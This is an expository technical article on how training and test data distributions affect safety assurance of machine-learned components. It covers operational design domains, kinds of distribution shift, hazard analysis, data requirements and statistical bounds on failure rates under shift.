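# Data distributions in the safety assurance of machine-learned components

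## Why a safety claim about a learned component depends on its inputs

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fit to data by machine learning instead of programming it by hand, such as the pedestrian detector in a driverless car or software that marks suspected tumours on a scan. Before such a component goes into service in a car, an aircraft or a hospital, someone has to show that the system around it is acceptably safe. Engineers call this work safety assurance, and they developed most of its methods for machinery and ordinary software. These methods suit learned components badly, because how often a learned component fails depends heavily on which inputs it receives and in what proportions. A distribution describes those proportions as the probabilities with which different inputs, and the correct outputs for them, occur.

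Ordinary components have a written functional specification that testers can check them against. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as the specification of a learned component. That specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan that a car might meet. Developers fill the gaps by assuming smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. It is also hard to write the missing specification afterwards, because nobody knows how to state, in terms of pixels, what makes an image contain a car. Mathematical verification exists for some narrow properties but does not scale to large networks, so in practice most of the evidence comes from testing.

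### What a safety case claims and what a test covers

Safety claims are usually made through a safety case, a structured argument supported by a body of evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) takes its definition from the British defence standard Def Stan 00-056, which requires the argument to show that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". The evidence can include test results, analysis, historical records and expert judgement. Regulators in many hazardous industries already use safety cases, and the first UN regulation for fully driverless vehicles, from June 2026, is also based on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

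The most important part of the British definition for learned components is its last four words, "in a given environment". For an automated system, this environment is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the system or component is designed to work, such as weather, place, speed and time of day. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers start from the safety requirements on the whole system, work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard, and set requirements for that component. They then verify those requirements for the specified environment under stated assumptions, so the guarantees do not apply outside the ODD.

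Inside the ODD there is a second condition, less visible than the first. A developer tests a learned component by running it on labelled examples held back from training and counting the wrong answers. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct output and $f$ for the component, and let the loss $L$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true failure rate is then

$$R = \int L(y, f(x))\, p(x,y)\, dx\, dy$$

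and the count on the test set is an estimate of it. The distribution $p(x,y)$ sits inside the integral. Put a different distribution there and $R$ changes, even though $f$ is the same component down to the last parameter. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich put the consequence bluntly in a conference talk: as Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, summarised it, learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If operation concentrates on a region that the data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

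*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, recounts how an unnamed company tried to build a roadside detector for self-driving cars. Real annotated images were too expensive, so the company added synthetic ones from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. The test correctly measured the failure rate on rendered roads, but not the rate on real roads, which was the one that mattered for driving.

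### How a distribution can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution used to train or test a component and the distribution in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$, and in each standard kind of shift, one factor changes while another stays fixed.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y|x)$ does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images are darker and lower in contrast, but the correct label for an image of a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

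Label shift is a change in $p(y)$ with $p(x|y)$ fixed. Suppose a component that classifies road users as pedestrians or cyclists is moved from a city where 5% of road users are cyclists to one where 40% are. Cyclists look the same in both cities, but a blurred distant figure that was almost certainly a pedestrian in the first is much less certain to be one in the second. The best classification of an ambiguous image therefore depends on the proportion of cyclists.

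Concept shift is a change in $p(y|x)$, so the same input now has a different correct output. Suppose a component infers the speed limit from the look of a street, and 30 mph is the right answer for a lit street without signs. If the law lowers the default to 20 mph, the images stay the same but the component's answer for those streets is now wrong. The textbook chapter gives an extreme case in which all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats overnight. In both examples the distribution of inputs is unchanged, so nobody could detect the shift without fresh labels.

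The literature does not use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, set out to standardise the vocabulary after finding that some authors defined covariate shift as leaving $p(y|x)$ fixed and others defined it as changing $p(y|x)$. They define label shift as above but call it "prior probability shift"; *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses both terms interchangeably with "prevalence shift". In work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, a change in $p(y)$ often has a different meaning. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses it for the arrival of classes that were absent from the training data, and Hodge and colleagues give the standard formula for label shift but illustrate it with a new class. A new class is a different problem from a change in the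 proportions of existing classes, because a classifier that can only answer "pedestrian" or "cyclist" has no correct answer for a horse. "Semantic shift" is a clearer name for the arrival of new classes, and "label shift" is best kept for changes in proportions.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also restrict covariate shift to problems where the input causes the label, as when a customer's spending behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Taken literally, this would exclude most road perception, where the pedestrian being labelled causes the pixels in the input image. Engineers ignore the restriction, and this is usually justified because $p(y|x)$ stays fixed in either causal direction if the image determines the label. Real changes can also alter several factors at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed cases where both $p(x)$ and $p(y|x)$ change, but set them aside as too hard to solve.

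### Three regions of input space

Distributions describe inputs in bulk. For a single input, such as one camera frame, engineers ask instead which region it falls in. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw three overlapping regions, which they then tried out on runway detection during landing. One is the ODD, here the set of all images that comply with the specified operating conditions. Another is the in-distribution region, made up of inputs like those the training distribution produces; anything outside it is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The last is the model scope, a term from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. It is the set of inputs on which a particular trained model is in fact correct,

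$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. Train a second model on the same data and its scope will probably differ, while the ODD and the in-distribution region stay where they were.

Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution region and the model scope inside the ODD, but they acknowledge that this is a choice and that the regions need not be related in theory. Safety authorities recommend collecting training data to represent an ODD fixed beforehand, and Dario and colleagues assume in their drawing that developers did so. In the runway images they used, more than a third of the training set lay outside the ODD, and they removed those images.

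Traffic signs, which Hodge and colleagues use for a similar diagram, illustrate three places where failures can arise. First, a car built for the European market may meet a Chinese sign. That input is outside the ODD, and the system should not be operating there at all. Such a limit is harder to enforce than to state, because a car that must stay out of fog needs some way to recognise fog, and if that is another learned component, it will make errors too. Second, the car may meet a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images. The sign is inside the ODD, so the safety case includes the claim that the car can handle it. Better data collection would help here. Third, the model may misread a sign that is inside the ODD and well represented in the training data, perhaps because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score, even though that made it less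 accurate on this sign. Better data collection would help much less in this case.

The last two regions are distinct because an input's familiarity does not determine whether it is safe. Guérin and colleagues tested a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes, brightening the test images in steps. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightening increased. At the first step the images already differ from the training data, but the network still classifies four in five correctly, presumably because the shapes that distinguish a truck from a ship survive a change in brightness. A rule that rejected all of these images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. The same rule would accept every original image, including the 6.3% that the network misclassifies.

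Errors on familiar inputs have many causes. The image may be ambiguous, as with a distant figure at dusk, or human annotators may have labelled some training images wrongly. The model may also rely on an incidental pattern in the data. The National Academies mention a classifier for bears and dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a model could misclassify a dog in the snow even if the image were not unusual.

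A model's confidence does not reliably show whether an input resembles its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. It learned features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane can happen to match some of them. A model can also be uncertain about an ordinary input because two known classes look alike.

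It is also unclear which inputs count as "unfamiliar". Guérin and colleagues find no principled way to decide whether the images at the first brightening step are out of distribution (OOD). Researchers usually avoid the question by treating the held-out test images as in-distribution and choosing some other set to count as OOD. The model scope is more sharply defined, but checking whether an input belongs to it requires knowing the correct answer for that input, which the system doesn't have in operation.

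### Exposure and the overall failure rate

A safety case needs a number, or at least a bound, for the component as a whole. To get one, engineers divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, within which they treat the failure rate as constant. The list of situations with the probability of meeting each in use is the operational profile. The overall failure rate is then

$$R = \sum_s P(s)\, r(s)$$

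where $P(s)$ is the probability of situation $s$ and $r(s)$ is the failure rate in it.

Take a pedestrian detector that misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 5% in fog, and suppose for simplicity that these are the only two situations. Where fog accounts for 5% of encounters,

$$R = 0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 5\% = 0.345\%$$

Now move the car to a foggy coast where the share is 30%:

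$$R = 0.70 \times 0.1\% + 0.30 \times 5\% = 1.57\%$$

The detector misses about four and a half times as many pedestrians, even though the component is unchanged. The images are still within the ODD, and the training data may have included plenty of fog. Only $p(x)$ has changed, so this is a covariate shift, but individual images need not look unusual.

Even at the first location, fog accounts for one encounter in twenty but nearly three-quarters of the misses. A tester who gathered images only on clear days would report a miss rate of 0.1%, which would be accurate only for clear days. Higher error rates in rarer situations are typical because training normally minimises average error. As the National Academies explain, it tends to do this by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, so error rates rise when the rare cases become common. Their report gives the example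 of a medical imaging system that is trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

With the formula, a safety claim can state its assumption explicitly. If the detector must miss no more than 1% of pedestrians, it meets that requirement as long as fog makes up less than about 18% of encounters, which an operator can check. A claim that holds for every operational profile has to use the miss rate in the worst situation, which here is 5%. The National Academies lean towards this stricter reading when they call for components with verified accuracy throughout the operational design domain.

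Both inputs to the sum are easy to get wrong. For fog, $P(s)$ must be the share of pedestrian encounters that happen in fog, which can differ a lot from the share of hours or miles because people may stay indoors. $r(s)$ is constant only if the situation is defined narrowly enough. Sea fog may be thicker than the valley fog in the test images, in which case the 5% failure rate no longer applies and reweighting will not correct it. Splitting fog into thin and dense helps, but the number of situations grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four types of road make sixty combinations, and each needs enough test data to estimate its own failure rate.

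## Expert analysis: from hazards to requirements on data

Most teams cannot thoroughly test sixty combinations of weather, light and road, and the list still leaves out conditions that could matter, such as the height of the sun. Engineers use hazard analysis to decide which conditions deserve attention. Specialists start with the accidents they want to prevent and work backwards to the circumstances that could cause them. For a learned component, they also have to turn those circumstances into requirements on the data.

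### From an accident back to a dataset

Much of the vocabulary comes from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) defines a loss as an event that some stakeholder wants to avoid, and a hazard as a system state that may lead to a loss. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, a condition the system must satisfy to prevent that hazard.

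*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adds the steps inside the component. A trained model has insufficiencies, which are persistent weaknesses due to causes such as gaps in the training data. An insufficiency leads to an error only when some feature of an input, called the triggering condition, exposes it. The error becomes a safety failure only if later processing does not compensate for it.

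One hazard for a driverless car is closing on a pedestrian in its path with too little room left to stop. The loss that could result is the pedestrian's death. The pedestrian detector contributes to this hazard if it misses the person in so many consecutive camera frames that the planning software doesn't brake in time. One missed frame would probably do no harm, so the engineers look for conditions that could make the detector miss a person for a second or more. A low winter sun almost straight ahead could do this, because it reduces the pedestrian to a dark outline and throws flare across the lens. A wet road makes the glare worse. If the recording cars mostly drove between mid-morning and mid-afternoon, the training data contain few pedestrians seen in these conditions.

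The engineers can now write a requirement on the data. The training and test sets must include pedestrians filmed with the sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 30 degrees of the camera's axis, on wet and dry roads, at every distance from which the car might have to brake. Testers must also report the low-sun result separately, because these cases would barely affect an average over the whole day. This requirement is specific enough for a collection team to act on, unlike "varied lighting". More data may not be the best remedy, though. Burton also lists measures outside the model, such as checking the camera against radar or slowing the car in certain weather.

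Burton treats distribution shift as one of several causes of insufficiencies, and the remedy depends on the cause. If nobody thought of low sun, the specification was incomplete, and collecting the missing data makes sense. If the developers collected low-sun data in proportion to how often it occurs in Spain and the car now drives in Norway, the cause is a shift. In a sample analysis of pedestrian detection, Burton lists no design-time measure against shift, only the detection of OOD inputs during operation. This seems too narrow, because shift can cause misses as well as the false alarms he links it to, and an OOD detector may fail to flag a backlit pedestrian if the training data contained a few.

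Burton writes the requirement on the component as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$ about the environment, the output of the component $M$ must satisfy the guarantee $G$. Nobody can prove this for every possible camera image, so the requirement becomes a minimum probability of meeting the guarantee, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the operational design domain (ODD). Nobody can know those weights exactly for anything as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

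### How good the component has to be

Requirements also need numerical limits. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives them for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. Under aviation guidance, a failure with minor consequences may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Analysts divide this permitted failure rate among components using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to produce a hazard. After allowing for an average of two signs per flight, Pai obtains a limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ missed signs per taxi operation.

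Assigning software a failure probability departs from aviation practice, which relies on rigorous development instead. Pai justifies it by pointing out that a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random. The failure probability is then the true failure rate $R$ from the previous section.

The detector processes 12 images during the approach to a sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It therefore misses the sign if the detector fails on 7 or more. With a miss rate of $p$ per image,

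$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the limit at $p \approx 0.124$, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A detector that is wrong on one image in ten can therefore meet a target of two in ten thousand. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a minimum of 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution to estimate the miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a one in a thousand chance of a larger error.

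The derivation assumes that the 12 images are independent trials with the same miss rate. Low sun would break this assumption because it affects the whole sequence. Suppose 5% of approaches happen in low sun, where the detector misses 60% of images, and that it misses 7% otherwise. The average miss rate is 9.65%, which meets the requirement. In low sun, however, the system would miss about two signs in three. Overall, it would miss about one in thirty, more than 160 times the limit. A requirement on the average therefore needs separate requirements alongside it for any condition that could raise the miss rate throughout a sequence. Hazard analysis is needed to identify those conditions.

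### Hazard analysis when the component is a controller

Fault trees work best when analysts can list the failures of each part separately. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes the usual argument against relying on them, which is that some dangerous behaviour comes from interactions between parts. For example, a car can brake too late if the planner waits for a confirmation that the detector takes several frames to produce, even though both parts meet their own specifications.

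STPA therefore starts from control. After defining the losses and hazards, analysts draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each action and what feedback they receive. They then consider what would happen if each action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could occur, and add or change controls.

The evidence that this method finds real problems is encouraging but limited. The same work on frontier AI describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if caught earlier, though this is a judgement made in hindsight. The method is also slow and needs experts. Hong and colleagues used a language model to help analyse an app that recommends walking trails. The model produced 1,159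 hazards for less than two dollars, and the researchers merged these into 50. Listing hazards is clearly cheap now, but a long list can still omit an important hazard.

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, are harder to analyse because they often map sensor readings straight to actions, with no internal control structure for an analyst to draw. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) keeps the losses, hazards and unsafe actions of ordinary STPA but divides the mission into phases and adds experiments. These disturb the sensors, the motors or the surroundings in steps and record when the controller fails.

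They tried this on a simulated delivery drone flying through a forest. In 20 flights around a single tree, the drone succeeded every time in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. The success rate was 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. It was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The team concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of unchanging size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second.

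The results do not support that conclusion. One failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of one in five. More seriously, even in still air the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which the team had defined as a hazard. The team apparently based the wind limit on whether the drone got past the tree, instead of on its own list of hazards. It proposed extra training in rising wind and a larger penalty for passing too close, but left the results of retraining for later work. The experiment does show that adding disturbance in steps can reveal a weakness that a test in calm air would miss, although the method only works for disturbances that someone thought to include.

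### An operating domain described by its data

The ODD turns the conditions identified by hazard analysis into boundaries. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) describes the domain through the data a component can receive. It starts from parameters, each with a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution over its values. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the aircraft, such as temperature, wind and rain, or brightness and blur for a camera. Operational parameters describe the aircraft itself, such as altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters specify whether the component must still work when, for example, a sensor has failed or a control surface is damaged.

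Each layer of the design has its own domain. In one example, a learned component helps with take-off at speeds from 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the model inside the component covers only altitudes from 0 feet upwards, and the rest of the component has to handle lower airfields. Once the component is in service, heavy cargo aircraft turn out to exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers never meant to include cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement and the upper limit should have been Mach 0.5.

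Kaakai and colleagues sort data points by where they lie relative to such a domain. The table lists their examples for the model and the main consequences for the system.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Consequence for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, as intended | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Show that the model generalises; watch for drift and for regions of poor performance |
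| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Monitor extreme values; provide a fallback |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, within the intended use | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | As for edge cases, though the effects may differ |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Keep it from the model; use another function; check later whether the domain was too small |
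| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits outside the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways | Treat as an outlier |
| Inlier | A value that a data error has moved into the domain | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft | Cross-check with independent inputs |
| Novelty | Inside the domain only because its description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | Choose parameters better at design time; limit the outputs |

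Some of these names can mislead. "Edge case" usually means any rare or difficult situation, and "inlier" here means a corrupted value. The definition of a corner case is also inconsistent. It first requires at least one parameter to be at its limit, which would include every edge case, but later requires two or more, which is presumably what Kaakai and colleagues intended.

The categories are useful because they require different engineering. An outlier calls for a check on the inputs. For instance, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) requires a component that estimates a helicopter's weight to output a validity flag, which turns false when the inputs leave the ODD. Such a check cannot catch a novelty. In the example, the domain specifies only speed and altitude, and the model gives a response suited to Mach 0.225 because nobody included air temperature.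 The missing parameter looks like concept shift, as described in the previous section, because the same recorded input now has a different correct output. Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may be unable to detect novelties, since a parameter that would reveal them would already be part of the domain.

### Scenarios on the road, parameters in the air

Road vehicle engineers usually build their domains from scenarios. A scenario includes actors and a sequence of events, such as a child running out from behind a parked van on a wet evening. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation, so its first requirement is that tests cover all the essential scenarios, and experts still have to decide which ones those are.

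Scenarios capture timing and interaction, which a list of ranges leaves out, but ranges make it easier to tell whether an input belongs to the domain. An engineer can quickly check Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet against the limits, whereas engineers may disagree about whether a real street matches the scenario with the van. This is partly because the take-off component receives a few measured quantities, while a car's camera delivers millions of pixel values, none of which directly measures a condition such as a wet evening.

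The same problem arises in aviation when a system uses cameras. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) deals with a component that finds the runway during landing. Six parameters define the aircraft's permitted approaches: the distance to the aiming point (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), the vertical and lateral angles of the path, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. These parameters and the camera's focal length determine where the runway can appear in the image. Weather is harder to translate into image properties. Engineers have to express "mist" as ranges of contrast and brightness and justify each range, and the distribution within those ranges can differ between Toulouse and Montreal.

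Cappi and colleagues also limited the component to landing approaches with a single candidate runway, fully visible in the image. This makes the detector's task easier but shrinks the domain of the whole landing system, so they referred the restriction back to the system's designers for negotiation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead computes the domain from recordings.

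### Four properties of the data

Once the boundaries are set, analysts can specify requirements on the data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) says data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. AMLAS, a process for building safety cases for learned components, uses the same four properties.

Data are relevant if they match the intended use, so German road signs are not relevant to a car for British roads. Reviewers check where the data came from, whether controlled trials had a sound experimental plan, and whether anyone validated the simulator that produced any synthetic images. They also look for leakage, which means information in the training data that the component will not have in use. For example, patient identifiers can leak a diagnosis if patients who already have the disease received distinctive numbers. A surprisingly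 strong correlation between one feature and the correct answer is a warning sign of leakage.

Completeness is how well the samples cover the domain, including combinations of features. Analysts plot each parameter, compare densely and sparsely sampled regions, and search for large empty boxes in the parameter space. Ashmore and colleagues extend completeness beyond normal operation to inputs that result from faults elsewhere in the system or from attacks. A complete dataset therefore needs images taken with a fly on the lens, which is part of normal operation, as well as images taken through a cracked lens, which is a fault.

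The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that there are no safety gaps inside the ODD, and it suggests dividing the parameter space into small cubes and checking each one, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). The number of cubes soon becomes a problem, because dividing each of the six landing parameters into ten bands gives a million cubes, even without accounting for weather. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that existing guidance does not specify how to quantify completeness or which measures are adequate.

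To check balance, analysts count the samples in each class or range of a feature. If nearly everyone in a dataset is between 20 and 40, the imbalance is easy to see, but Ashmore and colleagues describe its effect on the model as an open problem. Developers can collect more of the rare cases or duplicate the ones they have. A training set with half its pedestrians in low sun may well produce a better detector, but if the test set has the same mix, testers have to reweight the results to match the operational profile.

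Accuracy covers errors in sensors, labels and recording software. Reviewers check sensor specifications, labelling procedures and version control. Some labels remain matters of opinion. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and two careful annotators could well disagree.

These properties can lose much of their meaning when they are turned into tests. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, give a sample requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, which exposes a fault in the labelling process. But 10,000 annotated images would pass even if they all showed clear days, so reviewers have to judge separately whether the set is large enough to characterise the ODD. Abbaspour and colleagues also stress independence, one of nine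 properties in the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800. Neighbouring frames from one video must not end up in both the training and test sets, or the test will partly measure memorisation of the training data.

### Conditions that no expert would list

All of this depends on people describing the relevant conditions in their own terms. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that this produces false confidence. Human descriptions work well for a mechanical part, where engineers specify a temperature range and a simple sensor detects when the part has left it. But a neural network operates on arrays of numbers, and the region where it works need not follow any boundary a person would draw. They show a widely used object detector labelling street art on a building as a bus. They think more detailed domain descriptions and more training data would close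 a few gaps but not remove the mismatch between the human description and the region where the network works.

The examples used to argue that human descriptions are inadequate in principle are illustrations, not measurements. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, after the system had repeatedly changed its classification of her. An expert could easily have included "person pushing a bicycle" in a list of conditions, so the accident does little to support the argument. The roadside detector that learned the texture of a game engine is a better example, because an engineer listing weather, light and road types would have no reason to add the texture of rendered kerbs. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) had already warned that nobody can rigorously explain which features a network relied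 on.

The gap resembles the novelty category, where the description lacks a parameter. If the input is two numbers, an engineer who studies the component's incorrect responses will probably realise eventually that air temperature is missing, but if the input is an image, the missing parameter may be a pattern that has no name.

Ryan and McDermid propose starting with the human description, training the model, and then probing it to find the domain in which it actually works. Safety engineers would analyse the gaps and retrain only if a gap posed a serious risk and the rest of the system could not deal with it more effectively. A monitor would check for departures from this measured domain, though brief ones might be tolerable. Its designers would not assume that fog or rain must be hard for the model because they are hard for people. Developers would also try to limit how much each retraining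 changes the domain, since a large change would invalidate the earlier safety analysis.

They are unsure whether this is feasible. One partial approach is to search for weak spots along dimensions that people can understand, as in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), but this can miss weak spots along dimensions that nobody defined. Probing without such dimensions gives results in the model's own numerical terms. Ryan and McDermid recognise that someone would have to translate these results back into an approximation of the real world, because an operator can't act on a region of pixel space the way they can act on a condition such as low sun, by keeping the car off the road.

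## Mathematical proofs: what can be guaranteed when the distribution changes

Hazard analysis covers only the conditions that somebody thought of. A mathematical bound on the failure rate does not require a list of conditions, because analysts can treat the component as a black box and calculate the bound from its errors alone. But the bound relies on an assumption about the distribution, which is harder to defend when the distribution can change.

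### The guarantee without shift

The simplest guarantee applies to a fixed model and $n$ independent test cases from the same distribution that the model will meet in use. Write $\hat R$ for the share of wrong answers in the test and $R$ for the true failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used to work out how many images of taxiway signs to collect, gives

$$P(R > \hat R + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

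Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 20 / (2n)}$, which is 0.012 for 10,000 cases. A detector that misses 0.5% of the test cases therefore has a true miss rate of at most 1.7%, with 95% confidence. The bound holds for any model and any distribution of images.

The conditions are easy to break. If developers try 100 models on the same test cases and keep the best one, its score may be partly due to luck, and the margin must increase to 1.9 percentage points. If the 10,000 cases are video frames from 100 drives, and all the frames in a drive tend to succeed or fail together, they may provide only as much information as 100 independent cases, which would make the margin 12 points.

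Hoeffding's inequality is also poorly suited to very low failure rates, because getting the margin down to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion cases. Bounds for tests with no failures need only about three million, and Bayesian methods can combine a failure-free record with earlier evidence.

### Two bounds on the damage from shift

Let $P$ be the distribution in the test and $Q$ the distribution in use. The component gets some set $E$ of cases wrong, where a case is an input together with its correct output. Its failure rate is $P(E)$ in the test and $Q(E)$ in use. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of cases. Since $E$ is one such set,

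$$R_Q \le R_P + TV(P,Q)$$

No tighter bound is possible without more information, because all the extra probability might fall on cases that the component gets wrong. That makes the bound almost useless for rare failures. Suppose a developer has proved a failure rate of one in a million, and the distribution then shifts by a total variation distance of 0.01. The bound rises to just over one in a hundred, ten thousand times the proven rate. A shift of this size is not unusual, and would happen if delivery robots appeared on the pavements and made up 1% of what the car encounters.

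A different way to limit the shift is to assume that no case becomes more than $B$ times as likely as before. Each wrong answer then counts at most $B$ times as much in the new failure rate, so

$$R_Q \le B \, R_P$$

This suits rare failures because it multiplies the old failure rate instead of adding to it. With $B = 10$, a failure rate of one in a million becomes one in a hundred thousand, and most of the original evidence still applies.

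When the pedestrian detector moved to a foggy coast, fog went from 5% to 30% of encounters and the miss rate rose from 0.345% to 1.57%. The total variation distance is 0.25, so the additive bound allows a miss rate of up to 25.3%. Fog became six times as likely and clear weather less likely, so $B = 6$ and the multiplicative bound is 2.07%, close to the actual rate. An operator could check the factor of six against weather records, as long as fog on the coast looks like fog in the test data.

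The multiplicative bound fails completely for cases that never occurred before. The delivery robots had probability zero in the test, so no finite $B$ covers them. The two bounds can be combined. If a share $\eta$ of cases in use is new, and the rest satisfy the limit $B$, then

$$R_Q \le (1-\eta)\,B\,R_P + \eta$$

If $B = 10$, the proven rate is one in a million, and one case in every 10,000 is new, then the bound is about 1.1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from the new cases, and further testing on the old distribution would not reduce that part.

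$B$ is also hard to establish outside simple examples with two kinds of weather. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, warns that the largest ratio found in a sample does not certify the true maximum. An input that is rare in the old data and common in the new may be missing from the sample.

### A distance that engineers can estimate

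Total variation has a similar problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two collections of photographs will normally have no image in common even when they come from the same distribution, so some set of images separates them perfectly.

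Ben-David and colleagues wanted to know when a classifier trained in one setting would work in another, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and handed to a new user. They began with an additive bound like the one above, but with a separate term for differences in the correct labels. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, names the two parts of a closely related bound "covariate shift" and "posterior drift", the latter being another term for concept shift. Ben-David and colleagues then replaced the distance with one that ignores any difference the models could not pick up:

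$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the failure rate of model $h$ in the new setting (the target), and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its failure rate in the old setting (the source).

The term with $\hat d$ measures how far apart the old and new inputs are. It considers only sets of inputs on which two models from the class $\mathcal{H}$ would disagree. To estimate it, engineers label the old inputs 0 and the new ones 1, and train a classifier of a matching kind to tell them apart. If its error rate is $e$, then $\hat d = 2(1-2e)$. Engineers need inputs from both settings for this, but not the correct outputs.

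The square-root term allows for sampling error. It depends on the number of unlabelled inputs $m'$ from each setting, the permitted probability $\delta$ that the bound fails, and the VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way.

Finally, $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class could achieve across both settings. If one user treats newsletters as spam and another reads them, no single filter can suit both, so $\lambda$ is large. For the component that infers speed limits from street images, a new default limit leaves $\hat d$ close to zero. Only $\lambda$ rises, to at least the share of streets whose limit changed.

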